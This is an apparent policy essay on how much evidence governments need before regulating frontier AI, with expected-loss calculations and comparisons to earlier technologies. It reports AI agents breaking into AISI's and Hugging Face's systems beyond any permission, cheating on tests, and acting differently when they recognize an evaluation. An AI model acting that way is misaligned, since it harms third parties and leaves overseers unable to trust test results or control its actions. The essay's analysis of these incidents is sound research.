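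*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), the company's paper on the search, reports that session transcripts show Claude noticing the odd repeats by reading the DNA directly. That is evidence against the suspicion that a person spotted them, but it doesn't settle how much the agents relied on experts. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, told CNN that such systems do well at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field" and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

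Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show who saw the pattern first. Publishing every prompt would help show how much the scientists steered the agents, but only Anthropic can inspect what Claude learned in training. The dispute matters beyond credit because the two sides disagree about how far Anthropic's models can replace rare experts, and Anthropic's judgment that its models can't yet help develop a new weapon depends on the same question.

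### Old crimes and new abilities

For hacking, the known-mechanism signal works as well as it did for the early internet. The attacks that Britain's cyber agency saw in the autumn of 2026 used familiar methods at greater speed and lower cost, so an official could have expected them without a theory of AI.

The signal fails for abilities no one has seen before. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, observe that models' general performance improves fairly smoothly with more computation, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". Earlier models solved 2 percent of the problems, and OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 percent.

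Part of that suddenness comes from how people read the scores. Going from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, just as going from 10 to 20 is, though it looks trivial. The jump from 2 to 25 percent took fewer than four doublings, so a regulator who tracked doublings would have been less surprised than one who waited for high scores. Tracking doublings helps only where a test for the ability already exists.

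An AI agent attacking strangers was mostly hypothetical in 2023, but by late 2026 the way it could happen had become familiar. AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The Hugging Face break-in also grew out of exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and Mythos 5 attacked real systems during an exercise that had no permitted solution. Anyone who gives a capable agent an impossible task and an internet connection may recreate these conditions.

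Whether a risk grows with use was the most reliable signal in the earlier cases, but it is less reliable for frontier AI. It fits fraud and ordinary hacking, which spread as tools get cheaper. But some dangers grow with a model's capabilities, however few people use it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model with no customers, so an official who watched only the number of users would have missed the largest incident of the year. The signal still correctly indicates that AI risks would outlast the boom, because models already downloaded would go on working even if investors lost interest and companies trained fewer new ones.

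### Why a company would warn about its own product

Ford didn't advertise its cars by warning that they might be dangerous. AI developers do issue such warnings, and there are two main explanations.

Cynics see the warnings as marketing. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells investors that the model is very powerful, and the resulting rules may be harder on small competitors than on the company that asked for them. Anthropic was selling shares in the year it withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

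The other view is that the people who build these systems are alarmed by what they see. Withholding a model means giving up sales. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehavior from "very low" to "low", citing the recent break-ins. The change is small, but a company that only wanted to impress customers would have little reason to include it in a launch document.

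Several observations would help to tell a company's sincere warning from marketing. The company should lose something by giving a sincere warning. The warning should be specific enough to test, and the company should accept the test even when the result might embarrass it. Outside tests should also support the warning, whereas marketing would tend to claim more than the tests show.

The companies' record is mixed. The head of OpenAI signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the company opposed California's SB 1047 the next year, though someone can fear AI and still think a bill is badly drafted. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI delayed some training and let outsiders study the incident, but it kept the right to remove material from their report. Anthropic published an unflattering account of AISI's 43 runs seven weeks after launching Mythos 5.1 without AISI's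 tests. Outside tests have so far supported the companies' claims about hacking, which are the easiest to check.

These facts are consistent with a company that believes its warnings and also profits from them, which is probably common. Officials seldom have to determine a company's motive, because motive matters less the easier a claim is to check. They can weigh AISI's results without knowing what Anthropic wanted. Motive is one of the few things they can judge a forecast by, but it is a poor guide, as it was with driverless cars.

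### Working once or working every time

Among the three earlier cases, whether a harm depends on the technology working as promised mattered only for driverless cars. It matters more for AI, where it also helps to ask whether the harm requires the system to succeed every time or only once.

A driverless car has to succeed nearly every time. According to Waymo's safety page, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car that got through 99.9 percent of its miles without an injury crash would have 1,000 per million miles, about 265 times as many. This is a large part of why impressive demonstrations in 2016 were a poor guide to the state of driverless cars in 2021.

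An attacker who can try again needs much less. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Mythos Preview finished AISI's small network in 3 of 10 runs. At that rate, ten attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. A model with a 1 percent success rate would need about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance. Those attempts would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the harder network.

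The formula overestimates the attacker's chances in some situations. Repeated attempts won't help if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires. Failed attempts can also alert defenders, and AISI's networks had none. Retrying takes little time or effort in hacking and fraud, but an attempt to produce a virus takes weeks of laboratory work and materials that a supplier might ask about. AI's unreliability is therefore a bigger obstacle to a biological attack than to a digital one.

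Ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare models, mostly show the hardest thing a model can do. Kelly and colleagues set out to measure what a model can do without fail. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and grouped them in families of four close variants. The five best models scored 100 percent on the families when a single success was enough, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time. Weaker models did far worse. The researchers built the questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores understate reliability on typical easy questions.

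Both numbers describe the same models, and people on opposite sides of the AI debate tend to quote the one that suits them. The floor is the right number for judging a promise, such as the claim that an agent can do an employee's job unsupervised, but the ceiling is the right one for judging a threat from an attacker who can retry. A model that miscounts coffee mugs may therefore still be able to break into a company.

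A developer's assurance that its agents won't attack strangers also depends on how they behave in the worst cases. If agents behave well in 99.99 percent of a million tasks, they still misbehave in 100.

### How long a restriction lasts

When China and South Korea banned coin offerings, issuers could move to Singapore. A restriction on an AI model can instead lose its effect as other developers catch up. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months. Other groups copied GPT-2 about as fast.

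If a legislature took a year to respond to a dangerous closed model, a similar model could therefore be free to download by the time the law took effect, possibly from a developer in another country. The lag between closed and open models is an average from past tests, and it could grow if open developers ran short of money or computing power, or stopped publishing their best work. On present evidence, restricting one company delays the spread of similar capabilities by months. Software makers can use that time to fix flaws, but it is harder to see what a school or an election office would do with five months.

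Publishing a model's weights also makes mistakes harder to undo. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, the company could change the software in every car, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people already have.

Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention may weaken with time, even as the evidence improves. They compare strong intervention to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. The argument is sound if the disease is dangerous, but in 1976 American officials acted early against a flu pandemic that never came.

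### Models that recognize a test

A crash test works because the car doesn't detect the test and change how it performs. Volkswagen's diesel cars came closest to an exception. By 2015 the company had sold hundreds of thousands of them in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution during it. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but AI models can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

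AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some of these changes came faster than the researchers had expected.

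A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently, and there is less evidence about behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, highlights Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic based these figures on tools that read a model's internal activity. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

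*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two versions of Claude Fable, the model sold to the public, a task that invited cheating. Adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut cheating from 34 to 7 percent in Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent in Fable 5.1. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one artificial task and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, tests of the newer model will make it look more honest than it is.

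A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During its break-in at AISI, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation and found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. It often attacked even when, if they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behavior as evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

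Given these two effects, a regulator can assume as a rule of thumb that misbehavior in a test shows a model is capable of it, whatever the model took the situation to be, while good behavior is weaker evidence because the model may have recognized the test. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

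A model could make a test understate its abilities by failing on purpose, but it can't fake control of a network it hasn't broken into, so AISI's successful hacking runs count in full as evidence of ability.

### Two forecasting records

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took between six and eighteen. Adding several years to their predictions, as the driverless-car forecasts of 2016 might suggest, would therefore generally have been too much.

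| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: fully autonomous cars in ride services | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving unit in 2022 |
| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves an open problem of the difficulty of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: AI's score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

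Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so this result supports his own view, although he also lists his misses. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, gives a very different impression. By August 2026 it had settled five high-profile predictions about AI and judged only one correct, that a model would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four it counted as misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

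The two records are compatible. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI at its best could do things like solve mathematics problems, and several prominent people expected it to replace workers sooner than it has. Todd agrees that large effects on employment and economic output haven't appeared. The 2016 forecasts about driverless cars were also about replacing people, which required the cars to drive reliably even at their worst. So the lesson of driverless cars applies much better to predictions about jobs than to predictions about hacking.

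*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress toward superhuman AI, has a record between the two. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had described. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. At that rate, a development the scenario puts twelve months away would take sixteen, a far smaller error than the one in Ford's forecast.

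A forecast of what AI will be able to do is still not a forecast of harm, and there are few past forecasts of harm to judge by. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was years early, while the intelligence agencies' warning of June 2026 about AI-assisted hacking was roughly on time. Officials cannot work out from two warnings how much to discount the next one.

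## How much evidence to ask for before acting

Officials who can't tell how far to discount a warning can still decide how much evidence they need before acting on it. Writers on AI policy disagree about how much to require, and some draw opposite lessons from the same history. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, opponents of regulation credit the light rules of the 1990s with creating the modern internet economy, while advocates of precaution blame the lack of rules for harm to mental health and democracy.

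### When a demand for evidence serves delay

In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047, partly because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen researchers, makes a more careful version of the argument. It says the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

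Casper and colleagues reply that such standards can leave governments permanently ignorant. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from a doctor defending tobacco in 1965, a physicist opposing action on climate change in 1990, and Lofgren's letter. The resemblance is a fair warning about rhetoric, but people would use the same words to resist a false alarm.

Their better argument is that companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons not to produce more. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong. Lawyers advise engineers against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court, so a government that waits for proof may be waiting for records that don't exist.

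Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what a company may do from rules about how it does it. In the food industry, an ingredient ban is the first kind and a nutrition label is the second. Uncertainty about an ingredient's effects can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, such as registering large models, assessing their risks and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

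One objection is that these duties are a burden. They answer that the largest developers had already promised to do the most demanding ones. Another objection is that disclosure leads to heavier regulation. They reply that this would happen only if the disclosures persuaded legislators, which is how democracy should work.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a government that requires audits without hiring people who can understand them gets only the appearance of oversight. Their example is the environmental impact statement, which American agencies must write before major projects. One can cost $250,000 to $2 million, and government auditors found little information on whether the benefits justify the expense. A reporting duty is therefore an inexpensive way to gather evidence only if someone competent reads the reports.

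### California's experts and the lesson of the internet

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom received *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) from a group of experts he had appointed. Two of its writers, Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, were among the seventeen researchers whose article Casper and colleagues had criticized. Yet the report recommended several of the measures on Casper's list, including incident reports, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. The two groups disagree mostly about bans and licenses.

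The California group counted simulations, theory and history as evidence, as well as observed harm. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They added that ExxonMobil's scientists had modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company stressed uncertainty in public.

Their main example of acting too late was the internet. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The group argued that researchers had long known about the weaknesses, and that the government missed its chance to fix them before they were built into a worldwide network.

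The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticized this history when the draft appeared in March 2025. The draft's evidence of early warnings was a 1976 article that attributed computer crime to disorderly operating systems. At that time nobody had defined the internet protocol, and personal computers hardly existed. A regulator in 1975 would have had to foresee a public network that its own designers weren't planning. The reviewer concluded that people can anticipate a technology's effects for three or four years at most, and beyond that must deal with problems as they arise.

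The critic is right about the 1970s. The nuclear comparison is weak too, because physicists had a precise theory of the bomb and nobody has one for AI. But three or four years is a long time in AI, as the rapid fall of AISI's test networks in 2026 showed. The review also found no evidence that frontier models had been a "game-changer" for malware and similar threats. That finding was defensible in the spring of 2025, but the events of 2026 have made it outdated.

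Both sides wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models. They also agreed that officials should look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

### Leaving it to the courts

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should do less about new technologies, because fear of them usually leads to legislation that protects established companies and goes out of date. In his view, lawmakers can't gather the scattered, changing knowledge they would need to write good rules, and large companies have the most influence over the drafting. He adds that general law on negligence, defective products, fraud and defamation already covers most harms.

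He and Frazier add that lawsuits bring out facts no legislator could have anticipated, and that slow court decisions are better than a lasting mistake. They cite California's fire-safety rule for furniture, which manufacturers followed nationwide, filling homes with flame retardants that may be toxic.

Section 230 gives this position some support, because judges might have adapted the libel rule for booksellers to websites if the statute, as courts read it, hadn't stopped them. Coin offerings are evidence against it, because Ripple didn't get its ruling until about a decade after its token went on sale.

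Money damages also work only if the victims survive and the company can pay. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't fully deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost far more than it owns. Lawsuits also depend on the records that lawyers tell engineers not to write, so courts would work better if companies had a duty to keep them. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for risks that are truly new.

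### Probabilities nobody can check

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who studied election deepfakes, reject the usual method of weighing such risks by estimating their probability. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no exact model, so any probability given for it is a personal judgment. Forecasters' figures often differ by a factor of ten or more.

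Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people didn't intend, a "speculative" risk because the true danger might be zero. Research might settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Until the danger of misalignment is clearer, Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that help whichever view is right, such as incident reports, better defenses and more expertise in government.

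The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that restricting a company's releases needs an especially strong justification because such a rule acts on predicted harm and burdens the company for what its customers might do. The rule also gains only months before open models catch up. The paper instead favors spending on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

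The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that nobody can dismiss a category of risk just by calling it speculative, and that governments should prepare before a danger is immediate. The incidents of 2026 also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organizations would give AI systems important powers only after the systems had proved reliable in minor roles. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone granting them access, though the company's response was roughly the correction that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

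### When the harm compounds

Kolt and colleagues argue that the damage from delaying safeguards depends on how the harm spreads. Imposing extra safeguards a year early means having them for about one extra year. If a failure in one system causes failures in others, a year's delay can multiply the damage many times. They would therefore let regulators act on the interim results of a safety test, before anyone has established the size of the danger.

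The argument for acting before the evidence is good applies only to harms that compound. Japan's reports of data breaches rose fivefold between September and October 2026. A compounding harm would look like this early on, but one jump doesn't show that the growth will continue. Unfair hiring software does damage in proportion to its use, so waiting for good evidence about it is much less dangerous. The harm from a bad rule can also compound if other governments copy it or companies build their products around it.

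### A calculation

Made-up numbers can show where these disagreements matter. Suppose a needless rule does 1 unit of harm, an unchecked lasting risk does 4, and the chance that the risk will last is 0.3. For simplicity, a rule prevents all the harm it targets, and a rule that turns out to be needed does no harm itself.

Acting now is a mistake only if the risk was passing, which happens 70 percent of the time:

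0.7 × 1 = 0.70

Never acting is a mistake only if the risk lasts:

0.3 × 4 = 1.20

A government can also wait a year for a test and then act only if the test gives a warning. Suppose the test detects 80 percent of lasting risks and gives a false alarm for 20 percent of passing ones. Suppose also that 1 of the 4 units of harm becomes unavoidable during the year. A lasting risk then costs 1 if the test detects it and the full 4 if the test misses it, while a false alarm costs 1:

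0.3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) + 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.48 + 0.14 = 0.62

Waiting is slightly better than acting now. But if 3 of the 4 units become unavoidable during the year, the result changes:

0.3 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4) + 0.14 = 0.96 + 0.14 = 1.10

Waiting a year stops being worthwhile once the delay adds more than about 1.33 units of loss, or a third of the harm. A better test wouldn't help much in the fast case, because even with a perfect one, the loss from waiting would be 0.3 × 3 = 0.90, which is more than the loss from acting immediately.

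The government could also act now and drop the rule after a year if the test gives no warning. Suppose a needless rule causes a loss of 0.25 in its first year. If the risk is passing, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40. If the risk lasts, the government wrongly drops the rule 20 percent of the time and suffers the full loss of 4, so the average is 0.80. The overall average is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.52.

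| Choice | A year's delay forfeits 1 | A year's delay forfeits 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and keep the rule | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Never act | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Wait a year for the test | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Act now, drop the rule if the test gives no warning | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The temporary rule does well because it allows time for the test without giving anything up. If the government fails to drop the rule, as South Korea failed to for nine years, that advantage disappears and the loss returns to 0.70. A temporary rule also requires a test that works while the rule is in force, when the harm may not be visible.

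### Which numbers people dispute

For AI, people dispute every input. Narayanan and Kapoor would object first to the 0.3. In this example, acting now beats never acting whenever the chance is above 0.2, so a forecaster who puts it at 0.1 and one who puts it at 0.3 would give opposite advice.

The size of the harm matters even more. If an unchecked risk would do 400 units of harm instead of 4, acting is worthwhile even when the chance is about one in 400. People who fear extinction can therefore favor strict rules without thinking it likely. But nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 100 from one in 10,000, and in this example the right decision depends on which it is.

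Dickinson would put the loss from a needless rule well above 1, since a statute can last for decades, while Casper and colleagues would put the loss from a reporting duty far below 1. If better records improved the test to 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, the loss from waiting in the slow case would fall from 0.62 to 0.38. A reporting duty that achieved this would be worth adopting if it caused a loss of less than 0.24.

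How good a test is depends on the danger it tests for, since a test can give stronger evidence that a model is able to hack than that it will behave well.

The assumption that the rule works is the easiest to overlook. If a rule prevents only half of the harm, the expected loss from acting now is 0.70 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.30, which is more than the loss from never acting. The rule has to prevent at least 58 percent of the harm to be worth adopting. The strongest argument against restricting one company's model when similar ones will be free to download within months is that the restriction may prevent too little harm. The calculation also leaves out freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state shouldn't limit what people do on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, and no one knows what number to give that objection.

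### How the tools fared in the three cases

The choice of tool affects most of these inputs, including what a mistake costs and how soon anyone notices it.

| Tool | Internet content | Driverless cars | Coin offerings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Reached child pornography, but Section 230 blocked most suits against platforms | Recalls worked, usually after repeated incidents | Telegram returned $1.2 billion, but other cases took years |
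| Reporting duties | Companies' reports now supply the main count of luring | Exposed patterns of crashes, though not rates | Largely missing; South Korea had to send out a survey |
| Bans | Courts blocked both of Congress's 1990s laws | Narrow ones, such as Waymo's freeway ban, left other service running | Moved companies abroad while customers stayed at home |
| Permits | Not used in the early laws | California stopped Cruise within weeks, but Uber had left for Arizona | Japan's rules protected FTX customers; the Bahamas' license didn't |
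| Expiry dates | None | None in Nevada's law or Arizona's order | None, and South Korea's ban lasted nine years |

Enforcing existing law was the quickest response to begin but often took the longest to finish. It worked best when the harm fit an established category, such as selling an unregistered investment, and did little about dangers that had not yet hurt anyone.

Broad bans did worst. They failed in court or drove the activity elsewhere, and they produced no information about what people were doing. Narrow bans did better, partly because regulators could point to specific incidents.

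Permits worked where officials could withdraw them and companies couldn't easily operate without them. A robotaxi company has to use San Francisco's streets to serve the city, but an AI developer can serve Californians from almost anywhere. A license to train or release models would therefore have to cover a large market or apply in several countries. It would also have to require something useful, as Japan's license did and the Bahamas' license didn't.

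Reporting duties have the best record relative to their cost, but they are hard to draft. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a short, tightly defined list of events, because a flood of trivial reports can hide the serious ones, as happened with minor Waymo collisions. They would let regulators extend the list as the regulators learn more. California's law followed the first half of that advice, and lawyers can now argue over whether it covered the Hugging Face break-in. Companies also underreport. The group cites low compliance with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines, and suggests legal protection for those who report, like the protection pilots have.

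The three cases can't show whether expiry dates work, because none of the main early rules had one. Dickinson and Frazier recommend expiry dates because a legislature then has to find evidence to keep a rule, instead of evidence to repeal it. But legislators can renew a rule out of habit. Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers it had passed as temporary in 2001, and they didn't lapse until 2020. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to wait a rule out.

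### Trigger rules

People agree on a trigger rule in advance, and it takes effect only if a stated measurement or event occurs. This lets people who disagree settle what evidence would change their minds before they know the result. Someone who thinks AI-assisted attacks are unlikely can accept a strict rule that applies only if a test shows such attacks are possible.

AI companies' safety policies already include voluntary "if-then commitments", as Bengio and colleagues describe. If a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, for example, the company will add security, restrict access and monitor use. In a current case, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking at launch in November 2026. AISI published its supporting results on 1 December, after customers had the model.

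Legislators have mostly relied on a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used in training. Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a trigger by when officials can know the result, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

| Trigger | When officials can know | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training starts | Only with help from whoever runs the computers | A poor guide to danger |
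| Result of a danger test | After training | Yes, if they can use the model | Testers need access and good tests |
| Number of users | After release | Partly | Comes late, and misses models used only inside a company |
| A serious incident | After the incident | Often only through the company's records | Somebody may already have suffered harm |

*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the legal thresholds still don't count the computation a model uses while answering. A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) compares this to how banks behave under fixed capital rules, and proposes requirements that tighten when the leading companies' models are improving quickly. Those requirements would be harder to evade, but a company could then face stricter rules because its competitors' models had improved. The European Union has a more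 modest remedy, a scientific panel that can alert regulators to a dangerous model below the threshold.

A test result comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but its reliability depends partly on how many times the test is run. Suppose a law applies when a model takes over a test network at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would almost always trigger the law. One that succeeds 10 percent of the time could still be useful to a patient attacker, but it would fail to trigger the law about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With thirty attempts, that would fall to about 4 percent. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, thirty attempts would come to about $5,000.

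*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that rules based on standard tests inherit the tests' flaws. Models can reach the maximum score, or a developer may have trained them on the answers. These flaws are a serious problem for a rule that approves a model because it scores well on safety. They matter less for a rule that takes effect when a model breaks into a network in a test, since a perfect score still triggers it. But once strong models reach the maximum score, the test can't distinguish between them, and building a harder one takes months.

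A trigger is a way of waiting for evidence, so it has the same weakness as waiting does in the calculation. If most of the harm becomes unavoidable soon after the test, a trigger set at the dangerous level fires too late. Legislators can deal with this by choosing an earlier warning sign. A trigger tied to the fall of AISI's small network would have fired about eight months before the institute reported the fall of the hardened one. Hospitals and software makers would have had that time to prepare, plus the months that open models usually take to catch up. An earlier trigger would also produce more false alarms, so the duties it sets off should be mild, such as outside testing and early access for defenders.

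### Who takes the measurement

In late 2026, the developer or a tester it has invited usually runs the test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the computation thresholds rely on figures the companies report themselves, and that Britain's testing before release depends on the developers' consent. Anthropic broke no rule when it released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to AISI. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and compliance was poor.

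Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) reviews proposals that American legislators may take up next. One would require a company to test its internal models before using them to build successors, which would address the kind of model involved at Hugging Face. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and doubts that the company's own judgment is enough.

Government agencies struggle to hire people who understand these systems. Private firms could do the testing instead, but Lorica notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage investments got top grades. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. The testers' independence would still depend on who pays them and who can refuse them access. Anthropic has given METR researchers access similar to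 an employee's, which is far better than a brief visit, but Anthropic could withdraw it.

Companies can also influence the measurement before anyone takes it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. A regulator risks this at every step if it lets developers design the tests, choose the testers and explain the results.

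A statute could reduce the problem by fixing the test, the number of attempts and the tester's access in advance, and by funding the tests with a fee on all large developers. It could also treat a refusal of access as a positive result. A developer would then lose by refusing, much as Cruise, which needed a permit, lost by misleading the California DMV. This rule would also give the testers real power, and a shortage of testers could delay safe products. The duties should therefore not begin until the testing body has enough staff, a condition that Dickinson and Frazier call a "sunrise clause". Congress would have to pay for that staff before the danger was proven.
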